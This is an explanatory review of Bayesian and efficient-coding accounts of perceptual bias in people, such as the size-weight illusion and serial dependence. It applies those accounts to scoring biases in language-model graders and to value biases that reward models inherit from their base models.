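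The direction of the bias can also depend on the observer's task. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford derived the best allocation of precision for several goals and found that J should be proportional to p raised to some power γ. The bias is toward common values if γ is below 1 and away from them if γ is above 1. The table gives the result for the example above, with the noise at the true value held fixed.

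| Goal of the encoding | γ | Average error at a true value of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal precision everywhere) | 0 | −0.40 |
| Accurate estimates (least squared error) | 2/3 | −0.13 |
| Smallest average discrimination threshold | 1 | 0 |
| Choosing the larger of two values, with a reward equal to the value chosen | 4/3 | +0.13 |
| Most information about the stimulus | 2 | +0.40 |

An observer who makes the best use of limited precision should therefore err toward the expected value when estimating and away from it when comparing. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford cite an experiment by Brayanov and Smith that found this pattern for weight. People erred toward the expected weight in a task that measured their estimates indirectly, and away from it when they had to say which object was heavier.

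A bounded scale adds a third influence. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation*, analyse judgements of proportion, such as the percentage of black dots in a display. No estimate can fall below 0 or above 100 per cent, so noise near either end tends to move estimates inward. Their formula for the bias adds this effect to the attraction caused by the prior and the repulsion caused by the encoding. When they inferred the prior and the encoding separately from people's judgements, the two did not always match as efficient coding requires, so knowing one may not be enough to infer the other.

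### A wider test with fifteen cubes

Most experiments on the size-weight illusion use objects of equal weight and obviously different size. Pisu and colleagues tested a wider range by filling 15 plastic cubes with sand, polystyrene pellets or brass, so that some cubes had equal densities, some had equal weights, and in a third group the larger cubes were also denser. Thirty people lifted the cubes in pairs (105 different pairs in all), one cube in each hand, and rated how heavy each felt relative to a reference cube that counted as 50.

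The researchers had thought the illusion might reverse when the cubes were nearly the same size, because the brain might average expectation and sensation when they differ only slightly, as it does in other tasks. But the smaller cube felt heavier in every equal-weight pair, which counts against the old idea that the illusion depends on a large violation of expectations.

Across all the pairs, denser cubes felt heavier than their weight alone would explain. This effect was about three times as strong when the two cubes weighed the same as when their weights were far apart. The usual experiments, which compare equal weights, therefore study density where its effect is strongest. A cube also felt slightly heavier next to a heavy neighbour, which is an averaging effect rather than a contrast. Pisu and colleagues summarised these results in a formula that accounts for 98 per cent of the variance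 in perceived weight, though they acknowledge that it does not explain why people perceive weight this way.

Pisu and colleagues also built an efficient-coding model in which perception is repelled from the expectation that two objects have equal density. It explained 98.8 per cent of the variance in the perceived ratio of the two weights, and the fitted prior resembled the statistics of everyday objects, but the model failed on other measurements. People judged the ratio most consistently when the weights were similar, whereas the model predicted that consistency would depend mostly on the difference in volume. Repulsion should also have raised the perceived weight of one cube and lowered that of the other by similar amounts, but it did not. Bays's model, which treats each object separately, could not account for the influence of the neighbouring cube or for the pattern of consistency. It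 had earlier succeeded on pairs of equal mass, which could not reveal either problem. Pisu and colleagues concluded that none of the Bayesian models they tested explained the data.

Other findings also make it doubtful that expecting a certain weight is enough to produce the illusion. The illusion is just as large when the two objects differ in colour or surface material, which gives people less reason to expect equal density. In *A new audio cue to object weight resembles a naturalistic weight cue*, people used a newly learned sound that signalled weight to plan their lifts, but the sound did not act like a natural cue in a test for a weight illusion. Longer experience may be necessary, since golfers experience an illusion with practice golf balls and non-golfers do not.

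### Attraction and repulsion in the same judgement

A person's judgement of what they see can be biased toward some recent stimuli and away from others. Fritsche, Spaak and de Lange (2020), in *A Bayesian and efficient observer model*, asked 23 people to reproduce the tilt of a long series of striped patches. Responses shifted by up to 1.66° toward the patch from the previous trial, and by up to 1.07° away from the patch seen four trials earlier. The repulsion faded slowly and was still detectable after about two minutes.

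Two further experiments suggest that the repulsion and the attraction arise at different stages. The attraction did not depend on where the patches appeared, but the repulsion was about twice as strong when the old and new patches appeared in the same place, which is consistent with an origin in early visual processing. A longer delay before the response strengthened the attraction from 1.08° to 1.64° but did not reliably change the repulsion. Fritsche and colleagues propose that the repulsion comes from encoding, which adapts to recent input, and the attraction from decoding, which is based on an assumption that the world is stable.

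*Attractive and repulsive effects of sensory history concurrently shape visual perception* (Moon and Kwon, 2022) found both attraction and repulsion from a single previous trial. The 32 participants reported the direction of moving dots. Their reports were biased away from the dots' direction on the previous trial and toward the direction they had reported on that trial. These two directions are usually almost identical, so an analysis that considers only one of them shows a net attraction. When they fell on opposite sides of the current direction, the two biases added up, and the average error reached 8°.

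Distraction can turn a net bias away from an earlier stimulus into a bias toward it. Akselberg, Cardona and colleagues (2025), in *Between repulsion and attraction in serial biases*, had people remember which way a teardrop pointed. Their answers leaned away from the previous teardrop's direction, but toward it when they had to name the colour of a word during the delay. This replicated an earlier experiment. *Quantifying effects of inattention on serial dependence in numerosity and orientation judgments* reports a compatible pattern, in which repulsion from earlier sensory evidence appeared mainly with full attention and strong stimuli, and attraction to the average stimulus appeared when attention was poor.

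The results in Ardasheva and Montagnini's *Motion direction biases around the clock* (2026) are harder to fit into either account. Twenty-one people saw clouds of dots in which only 5, 15 or 40 per cent moved together. In two of the three sessions, one direction came up on about 60 per cent of trials. The uncertainty was in the display, so the distinction between kinds of noise predicts attraction to the frequent direction. But when people misjudged the less coherent displays, they tended to avoid that direction, and mostly chose horizontal or vertical directions rather than its opposite. As the same people watched the same dots, their eyes sped up more in the first fifth of a second when the dots moved in the frequent direction, as attraction would predict.

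Judgements of size, colour and duration usually drift toward the middle of the range of stimuli. *Serial dependence does not build up to central tendency bias* (Niemi, Saarela and Olkkonen, 2026) reports the opposite for orientation, in a condition limited to a 70° range. After the researchers removed each person's usual errors around horizontal and vertical, judgements drifted outward by about 0.12° for every degree from the centre, even though they were still attracted to the previous stimulus. Efficient coding can bias judgements away from a peak in the learned distribution, but all orientations in the range were equally frequent, so an observer who had learned the distribution correctly would have had no peak in the middle.

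### Could a Bayesian model explain any bias?

A kind of model that can produce errors in either direction may be impossible to refute. Wei and Stocker acknowledge in *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood* that the prior and the likelihood in Bayesian models are "formally unconstrained". Pisu and colleagues similarly observe about their own model that a sufficiently complex prior can explain any pattern of bias.

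The size-weight illusion shows that the problem is real, because it has two opposite Bayesian explanations. Bays argues that perception is repelled from a realistic prior. In an earlier model by Peters and colleagues, perception is attracted to an unusual prior made up of three separate expectations, including one that smaller objects are both denser and heavier. When Pisu and colleagues fitted that model to data from their cubes, it explained only 41 per cent of the variance in the perceived weight ratios. The best fit also gave almost no probability to two objects having the same density, which does not match everyday objects.

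Wei and Stocker's answer is that efficient coding removes much of the freedom. The same distribution now determines the prior and the precision of measurement, so it has to explain two sets of data. Let D(θ) be the discrimination threshold, the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect near θ. Under their assumptions D(θ) is proportional to 1/p(θ), and substituting this into the formula for bias gives

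b(θ) ∝ (D(θ)²)′

The formula no longer contains the prior, and both remaining quantities can be measured. If the threshold grows in proportion to the stimulus, as it roughly does for many magnitudes, D² grows with the square of the stimulus, and the bias should grow linearly with the stimulus. Wei and Stocker found support for the formula in published data on orientation, direction of motion, the fineness of stripes and the rate of flicker. But it failed for the cubes, where a model that fitted the biases almost perfectly got the variability wrong.

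The proportionality does not fix the direction of the error, because its constant can be positive or negative, depending on the noise and on which errors the observer most needs to avoid. Perceived speed has the expected straight-line bias but with the opposite sign. Wei and Stocker suggest that people judging speed may need to be exactly right, for example to catch a moving object, and may gain little from being nearly right. That is plausible, but it explains the sign only after the fact unless someone separately measures how much different errors matter to the observer.

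A stronger test is to measure the prior before looking at the errors. Bays had measurements of everyday objects, but the prior that best explained people's judgements was about nine times as wide, on a logarithmic scale, as the distribution of real objects (a standard deviation of 3.22 against 0.361), which is a weakness in his model's fit. In *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation*, the prior comes from recordings of people moving about freely, who mostly head straight ahead. With this prior, standard Bayesian models predict that people will judge their heading to be closer to straight ahead than it is, so they cannot explain errors in the other direction. The errors also changed with the range of available responses, so some of the bias may arise when people report a percept rather than when they form it.

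Researchers can also measure or vary the noise. When people sit tilted in the dark and set a line to vertical, they err in one direction at tilts above 45° and in the other at smaller tilts. *Explaining attractive and repulsive biases in the subjective visual vertical* (Glasauer and Medendorp, 2026) accounts for both errors with one Bayesian model. It uses the variability of people's settings at each tilt, which is known separately from the errors, so there was less freedom to adjust the model to fit.

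### What this means for inferring preferences

Errors in inferring preferences do not always lean toward what is common. To predict their direction, one has to know the system's prior, how precisely it represents different answers, and where the noise comes from. Suppose that most of the answers in a reward model's training data are polite. The prior alone would lead the model to treat a slightly curt answer as more polite than it is. But if the network distinguishes finely among polite answers and coarsely among curt ones, it could exaggerate the curtness instead. Some reward models do penalise long answers, for example, although the more common complaint is that they favour them.

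Researchers can control stimulus noise and internal noise more easily in a reward model than in a person. Inconsistent ratings are roughly equivalent to noise in the stimulus, and disturbances to the network's activations are roughly equivalent to noise inside the observer. If the comparison with perception holds, randomly reversing some of the raters' choices should strengthen any bias toward the common kind of answer, while disturbing the activations should strengthen any bias away from it.

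## Language models tested as observers of length, distance and duration

Reward models and automated graders are usually built from language models, so they may inherit any systematic biases those models have as observers. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tests nine language models for such biases. The tasks come from psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to people's judgements of them, and the experimenter knows the right answer to every question.

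### Four tasks and three kinds of observer

In the first task, models estimate where a marker lies on a line, as a number from 0 to 1. In the second, they estimate the ratio of a shorter line to a longer one. In the third, they estimate the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and in the fourth, they estimate how long a conversation lasted from part of its transcript. The first three tasks are presented as text, as an image or as both. In the text versions, typed characters represent the lines and a written description represents the path. The researchers asked for only a number and switched off extended reasoning where they could. GPT-5 Mini does not allow this, so they set its reasoning to the lowest level.

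Each task had three sessions, one each for short, medium and long stimuli, and their ranges overlapped. Values were spread evenly across each range, and the model could see earlier stimuli and its own answers to them. Because of the overlap, the same stimulus could appear in sessions with different averages. Suppose the stimuli average 0.3 in one session and 0.5 in another, and an observer gives the current stimulus a weight of 0.8 and the session's average a weight of 0.2. The observer then estimates a marker at 0.4 to be at 0.38 in the first session and 0.42 in the second.

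The researchers fitted three kinds of observer to the answers. The linear observer's estimates follow a straight line, with some noise. The static Bayesian observer takes a weighted average of the stimulus and a fixed prior mean. The sequential Bayesian observer keeps a running estimate and moves it part of the way toward each new stimulus.

Llama-4 Maverick's estimates of line ratios leaned toward the middle of the range, as people's estimates typically do. More accurate models generally showed stronger evidence of Bayesian behaviour, and the evidence was stronger for images than for text. The best models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o) were about as accurate as people who did the tasks on a website, or more accurate.

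### Why a pull toward the middle proves little

The static Bayesian observer's estimates, plotted against the stimulus, form a straight line whose slope is w, the weight on the stimulus, so a linear observer can produce exactly the same answers. A model that tends to avoid extreme numbers would show the same pull toward the middle without representing uncertainty. High accuracy can also hide a Bayesian strategy, because a model that reads every stimulus almost perfectly has a slope near 1 and shows no pull, even if it would cope well with a blurred image.

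Degrading the evidence to see whether the slope changes is a more informative test. In a session where the markers average 0.3, an observer with w = 0.8 estimates that a marker at 0.5 is at 0.46. If blur lowers w to 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.40. If the observer were following a fixed habit, the estimate would stay at 0.46.

Ma and colleagues built their Bayesian consistency score on this idea. They made five changes, each of which should increase the weight on the prior. Two blurred the images, one by a constant amount and the other by an amount that grew during the session. A third gave the model a longer history of earlier trials. The fourth added instructions saying that the data were noisy and that the model should behave like a Bayesian observer, and the fifth added the range of the last ten values to the instructions. For each change, a model gains a point if its weight on the prior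 rises or stays the same and loses a point if the weight falls. It scores zero if the weight exceeds 0.9, because it is then almost ignoring the stimulus. With five changes and three tasks, the total can range from −15 to 15.

| Model | Line ratio | Marker location | Path distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
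| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The fractions presumably come from averaging over resampled data. The two highest totals are unlikely to be due to chance, while the two lowest are about what a model with no consistent tendency would get. But only the blurred images made the evidence worse, and a model could earn six of the fifteen points by responding to the changed instructions, one of which mentions the very behaviour the score is supposed to measure. The score also doesn't depend on the size of each change, so a model that adjusted far too little would still get full marks. When the researchers gave the models a deliberately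 misleading range, errors increased, which suggests that the models relied on the range whether or not it was right.

### Combining text and images

Someone with two independent, unbiased estimates of the same quantity should weight each by its precision, the inverse of its variance. This is the familiar weighted average, with a second cue in place of the prior. Suppose the text estimate has a standard deviation of 1 and the image estimate a standard deviation of 2, giving precisions of 1 and 0.25. The text then gets a weight of 0.8, and the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.89. Equal weights would give 1.12, which is worse than using the text alone. People come close to precision weighting when they combine sight and touch.

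GPT-5 Mini did not come close to the best weighting of text and image on the path task. Its error from the written description was 1 per cent of the error from always answering with the middle of the range. Its error from the image was 20 per cent of that baseline, the lowest of the nine models. If these errors are treated as standard deviations, the image should get a weight of about 1/400. Yet when GPT-5 Mini had both, the image still affected its answers. It had the highest consistency score and was nearly perfect on the text, so neither result guarantees that a model will disregard a poor source when a good one is available.

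Llama-4 Maverick did better than the precision rule predicts from its separate text and image answers. This is possible because the rule is optimal only among weighted averages of the two answers, and a network that receives both inputs can combine them in other ways. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) gave models conflicting text and images. The models' preferences shifted with the reliability of each source but departed systematically from the ideal.

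### Graders that avoid the ends of the scale

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and the grades can become training data for reward models. A grader that is uncertain about an answer's quality might give it a typical score. GPT-5 Mini's trouble with the path task suggests that a grader could also read an answer correctly and still let irrelevant information affect the score.

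*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found that models' scores were squeezed toward the middle on a test in which clinicians screen for cognitive impairment by asking patients to draw a clock, then score the drawing from 0 to 5. Of the 97 drawings that should have scored 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a score of 1, and of the 100 that should have scored 5, it gave 60 a score of 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet squeezed their scores even more. Giving GPT-5 thirty scored examples raised its accuracy from 22 to 52 per cent on the best drawings, but only from 35 to 41 per cent on the worst.

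Some errors toward the middle are unavoidable, because a drawing that deserves a 0 or a 5 can only be misgraded in that direction, so it is more informative to compare GPT-5 with a vision network trained on clock drawings. The rate of these errors was 34 per cent for GPT-5 and 26 per cent for the network, a real but modest difference. GPT-5 also gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can give extreme scores but avoids them. However, a grader that merely moved scores toward the middle would still give more 5s to the better drawings. GPT-5 may have had trouble distinguishing 4s from 5s, or it may have applied a different standard from the human scorers.

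Language models used as graders do not always favour the middle score. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes graders with their own scoring tendencies, including a preference for 4. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small models rate the relevance of search results from 0 to 3. The models overrated 45 to 67 per cent of the passages and underrated 5 to 12 per cent. A Bayesian observer that expected most passages to be relevant could make such errors, but so could one that misread the evidence.

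Some of the compression may arise when a grader reports a score rather than when it judges the answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers separately on a scale from 0 to 100. In 3,662 of 7,000 selected pairs, the two scores tied although one answer was better by the reference standard. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, it almost always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5 per cent of the time.

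### Earlier scores and verdicts

Anchoring is a pull toward a number that someone has just seen, even an uninformative one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a supposed earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores, by 0.03 points (Llama-3.3-70B) to 0.71 points (Claude 4.5 Sonnet).

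If a grader averages the old score with its own judgement, a lower old score should lower the new one more. When GPT-4.1 scored one summary, each extra point in the old score raised the new one by 0.27 points. Averaging with that weight predicts a total drop of 0.47, close to the actual drop of 0.43. But when the prompt told GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier scores, their values no longer affected the new score, which still fell by 0.46. For a piece of creative writing, the old score's value made almost no difference even without that instruction.

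Much of the effect may therefore come from the information that an earlier grader had rejected the text. Nothing in the models' input showed that the old score was random, and a rejection is normally some evidence of poor quality, so marking the text down was not clearly a mistake. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that endorsements, by contrast, moved choices toward the endorsed text for every model and task.

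A grader's earlier verdicts can also affect its later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had twelve models answer yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. The questions came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier ones, with answers that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. The history changed a model's usual answer in 15 per cent of cases. Fifty earlier questions had no more effect than five, although an observer gradually learning what to expect should have kept adjusting. Temkit describes the effect as a pull toward the prevailing answer, but its direction is in doubt. By the paper's own formula, "yes" became more common after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories, and a follow-up that measured two models' output probabilities found the same.

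Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found that three language models were more likely to accept a research proposal after rejecting the previous one than after accepting it. Each model judged the same 30 proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 per cent of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6 per cent of those that followed an acceptance. Up to about half of that gap could arise because a good proposal that has just appeared can't appear again in the same batch, but the effect remained in all three models when Li and Ding controlled for the quality of each proposal. It resembles the repulsion from earlier stimuli in vision, although a grader that aimed to accept a certain share of proposals would behave the same way.

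### Presentation order and difficult comparisons

When a grader compares two answers, the order in which they appear can change the verdict. The size and direction of this effect vary widely between graders. Among 21 graders in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro split its choices almost evenly between the two positions, while Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69 per cent of the time. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that graders on average favoured the first answer for every criterion and language tested, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), order effects nearly vanish when models reason at length before answering. Reasoning doesn't reduce every bias, however, since asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step made its anchoring worse in the test with the summary.

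Order seems to matter more when the comparison is hard. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found a strong link between order effects and the difference in quality between two answers. But they estimated quality from the graders' own verdicts and counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie, so their method itself produces part of the link. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using human ratings of relevance. The models they tested reversed 24 to 45 per cent of their verdicts when the passages swapped places, more often when the passages were closer in relevance. In about three-quarters of the reversals, the model gave its choice a probability above 0.95 in both orders, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) reports a weak relation of the same kind for pairs of research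 papers.

The first of the five predictions from perception would lead us to expect this, but a bias of constant size would also produce it. Suppose a grader follows the Bradley–Terry formula but adds half a point to whichever answer comes first. If the answers are equally good, each has a 62 per cent chance of winning when it comes first and a 38 per cent chance when it comes second. If one is better by three points, its chances are 97 and 92 per cent. The order now changes the result by 5 percentage points instead of 24, although the bonus is the same. The same explanation could also account for Temkit's results. Earlier verdicts shifted the answers by about 4 percentage points when a model had always given the same answer without any history, and by 13.5 when it had been most uncertain. To find out whether the bias itself grows as comparisons get harder, researchers would have to estimate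 the bonus separately for easy and hard ones.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kapetanovic and colleagues ran even the simpler test for compression or for anchoring on an earlier score, which is to vary how hard the material is to grade. Blurring the clock drawings by known amounts would do this directly. If graders fall back on a typical score when unsure, their scores should move closer to it as the blur increases.

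## Reward models that keep the values of their base model

To make a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, called the base model, and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. They then train the network on comparisons. Most of the network starts out unchanged, so what the base model learned from its training text could still affect the scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects by comparing reward models based on Meta's Llama language models with ones based on Google's Gemma models.

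### "Love" and "freedom"

Their method comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers. The study asked ten openly available reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write. Llama 3 has about 128,000 and Gemma 2 about 256,000. Scoring them all is certain to find a model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. Two of the models came from the same developer and had learned from the same comparisons, but the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and the Llama-based one to "freedom".

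One pair of models is weak evidence, and the results from all ten were inconclusive. The choice of base model accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in how similarly two models ranked the tokens, but its effect was marginal in an analysis that included the models' positions on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The two groups also differed in size, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion.

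The 2026 study tested the same ten models on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save computation, it scored only words from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists instead of whole vocabularies. One dictionary covers agency, which means pursuing one's own goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, which means relationships with others ("love", "friends"). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

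When prompted about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. It was also relative, since even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens in the full vocabulary, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

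The questions about the worst thing help check whether a model gives certain words high scores whatever the question. The pattern reversed for agency, communion and care, as it should if the scores reflect a value. It stayed the same for authority, loyalty and sanctity, so the two groups may differ in how they score those words generally rather than in what they treat as good.

No reference answer exists for whether love is greater than freedom, so these results can't show which group is mistaken. But if two reward models learn from the same comparisons and still disagree consistently, something other than the raters' preferences must be affecting the scores.

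### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the difference came from the base models, those models should show it before any training on comparisons. Christian and colleagues examined the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma the communion nouns, and the pattern again reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. Both the pretrained versions and those tuned to follow instructions showed this, so the difference goes back at least to pretraining.

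They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. The formula for a policy trained against a reward also works in reverse, giving the reward that would turn one model into another. Let p(y) be Gemma's probability of answer y and q(y) Llama's. With a drift penalty of strength β, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is

r(y) = β log(q(y) / p(y)) + constant

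This is called an implicit reward. It is defined even though nobody made Llama by training Gemma. The constant doesn't affect the ranking.

In practice, the raw formula gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose that Gemma gives a fragment of computer code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a hundred million. The logarithm of the ratio is 9.2. For a word whose probability rises from 10 to 50 per cent, it is only 1.6. The researchers therefore weighted each difference by the average of the two probabilities:

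score(y) = ½ (p(y) + q(y)) × (log q(y) − log p(y))

The code fragment now scores about 0.00000005, and the word scores about 0.48. To test the formula, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words related to authority, including "obedience" and "tradition". When they compared this copy with the original, the weighted score ranked all ten words at the top.

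They then compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B on the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share. "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap between the two words generally grew with the size of either model. The weighted score also rises when a model concentrates its probability on fewer answers, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have stronger values.

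### Training on identical comparisons

Controlled training runs give the best evidence that reward models inherit the difference. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same settings and data. They used either Skywork, a collection of about 77,000 comparisons, or subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a larger collection called Unified Feedback. Each run went through its data twice. They saved the model after every 1,000 training steps and repeated the exhaustive token search on each saved copy.

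In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first four saved copies and then levelled off without closing. Between the first copy and the last, the two models moved toward each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

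More data reduced the final gap, and the source of the data made little difference. Reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 comparisons. A reward model based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its distance from the others did not narrow during training on Skywork, and a gap remained after 106,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Each of these results comes from one trained model per condition, so some details could be due to chance.

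If the base model acts as a prior, the gap should shrink as relevant comparisons accumulate. In the Gaussian case, if each model's prior carries as much weight as n₀ comparisons, the share of the original gap that remains after n comparisons is

n₀ / (n₀ + n)

With n₀ = 20,000, for example, 61 per cent of the gap would remain after 13,000 comparisons, 16 per cent after 106,000 and 3 per cent after 630,000. The runs on different amounts of data roughly fit this pattern, but the Qwen-based model and the models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons do not.

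Repeated data makes the levelling off within a run less surprising. The gap stopped narrowing at around step 4,000. At 16 comparisons per step, the Skywork data lasted for about 4,800 steps, after which the model saw the same comparisons again. A Bayesian observer learns nothing new from a repeated comparison, so the gap should not have narrowed during the second half of the run. But repetition doesn't explain why Qwen's distance from the others failed to narrow even during the first pass.

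### Why some of the gap remains

Perhaps training changes the network too little. Christian and colleagues used a low learning rate and low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A network that can hardly change its representations may be unable to use more data. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested the extreme case by freezing the base model and training only a small scoring network on top. The resulting reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 63.9 per cent with 40,000 training examples and 63.8 per cent with 400,000.

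However, the reward models in the Skywork runs kept changing after the gap had levelled off. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, the Llama-based model reversed its ranking of about one in eight pairs of tokens, and the Gemma-based model about one in thirteen. These changes no longer brought the two models closer together on agency and communion.

The models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons are a special case, because they used a method that Yang and colleagues had designed to preserve what the base model learned. It keeps the part of the network that predicts words and trains it alongside the part that outputs scores:

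total loss = (1 − α) × comparison loss + α × text-generation loss

The second term helps the network keep its ability to generate text, and may also preserve the base model's values. No one has yet isolated its effect on the gap. On a set of unfamiliar comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the term raised accuracy from 73.4 to 79.8 per cent with 400,000 training examples, and from 70.3 to 78.7 per cent with 40,000. Assumptions that cause a bias can also reduce the average error, as they do for the listener who expects sounds from straight ahead, and they help most when evidence is scarce.

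Another possibility is that few of the comparisons bear on agency or communion. A comparison between two solutions to an equation shows which one raters prefer, but almost nothing about how they value love or freedom. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version of the Skywork data, which contained about 82,000 comparisons. At least 46 per cent of them concerned mathematics or programming, and the average response was 527 tokens long. Llama models wrote the responses in nearly three-quarters of the pairs, and a Llama-based reward model, itself one of the ten in the study, chose the winners. If these data favour any model's values, they might favour Llama's. That could help explain why the Gemma-based model moved toward agency, but not why the Llama-based model moved toward communion.

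Better evidence for this explanation comes from the training of language models themselves. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured the positions that Llama and Qwen models took on topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on example responses changed those positions quickly, but later training on two popular sets of comparisons hardly changed them. In most of those comparisons, the preferred and rejected responses took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone or style.

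The researchers then generated 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained language models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The models moved strongly toward positions they already favoured and only partway toward positions they had rarely taken. Relevant comparisons can therefore change a model's values, but the effect depends on where the model starts. When the researchers instead trained a reward model on the pairs and then trained the language model against it, the language model's positions barely moved. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this mostly to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ordinary reward-model training has no such penalty, so we can't infer from this result how much the reward model had learned.

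The usual data seems to contain some evidence about agency and communion, because the Llama-based and Gemma-based models did move toward each other. If it contains only a little, that would explain both the movement and the need for around 100,000 comparisons. Far less data may be needed when all of it is relevant, since 360 examples were enough for the Gemma copy that learned to prefer authority words. But that copy was trained with a learning rate twenty times as high and went through the examples 50 times, so stronger training could also explain why so few were enough. Adding a few thousand comparisons about freedom and love to the Skywork data, with all other settings unchanged, would test the effect of relevance separately.

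The available data has also grown. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduces eight reward models and a collection of 26 million curated comparisons, about 245 times as many as the largest controlled run used. If one comparison in a thousand were relevant, the collection would contain 26,000 relevant ones. It is an open question whether inherited differences survive training on that scale.

### What one-word answers can show

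Reward models learn from responses that are often hundreds of words long, so single tokens are unusual inputs for them. Some of the highest-scoring tokens are hard to interpret as values. By the end of training on Skywork, the top token was "groot" for the Llama-based model and a fragment of "merchantability" for the Qwen-based one. In the 2025 study, the original ten models were also used to rank 7,530 people, things and concepts as the greatest ever. "Unconditional love" came first for five models and "Sports bra" for one. The dictionaries reduce this problem by averaging over many words, but they can't show how a reward model would score an essay about freedom.

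The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, and Christian and colleagues cite the similar results as preliminary evidence that the one-word findings extend to longer answers. The searches for two- and three-token answers used only one model, which was based on Gemma. They show that "love" remains common among that model's high-scoring answers, but they can't show whether the difference between Gemma and Llama persists in longer text.

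The closest independent support comes from Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They gave language models short stories in which, for example, someone has baked a disappointing cake and asks a friend for an opinion. The model chose the friend's reply from eight options, including indirect ones such as "not amazing". From these choices they estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained two base models, a Llama and a Qwen, with every combination of two sets of comparisons and two training methods, and repeated these estimates throughout training.

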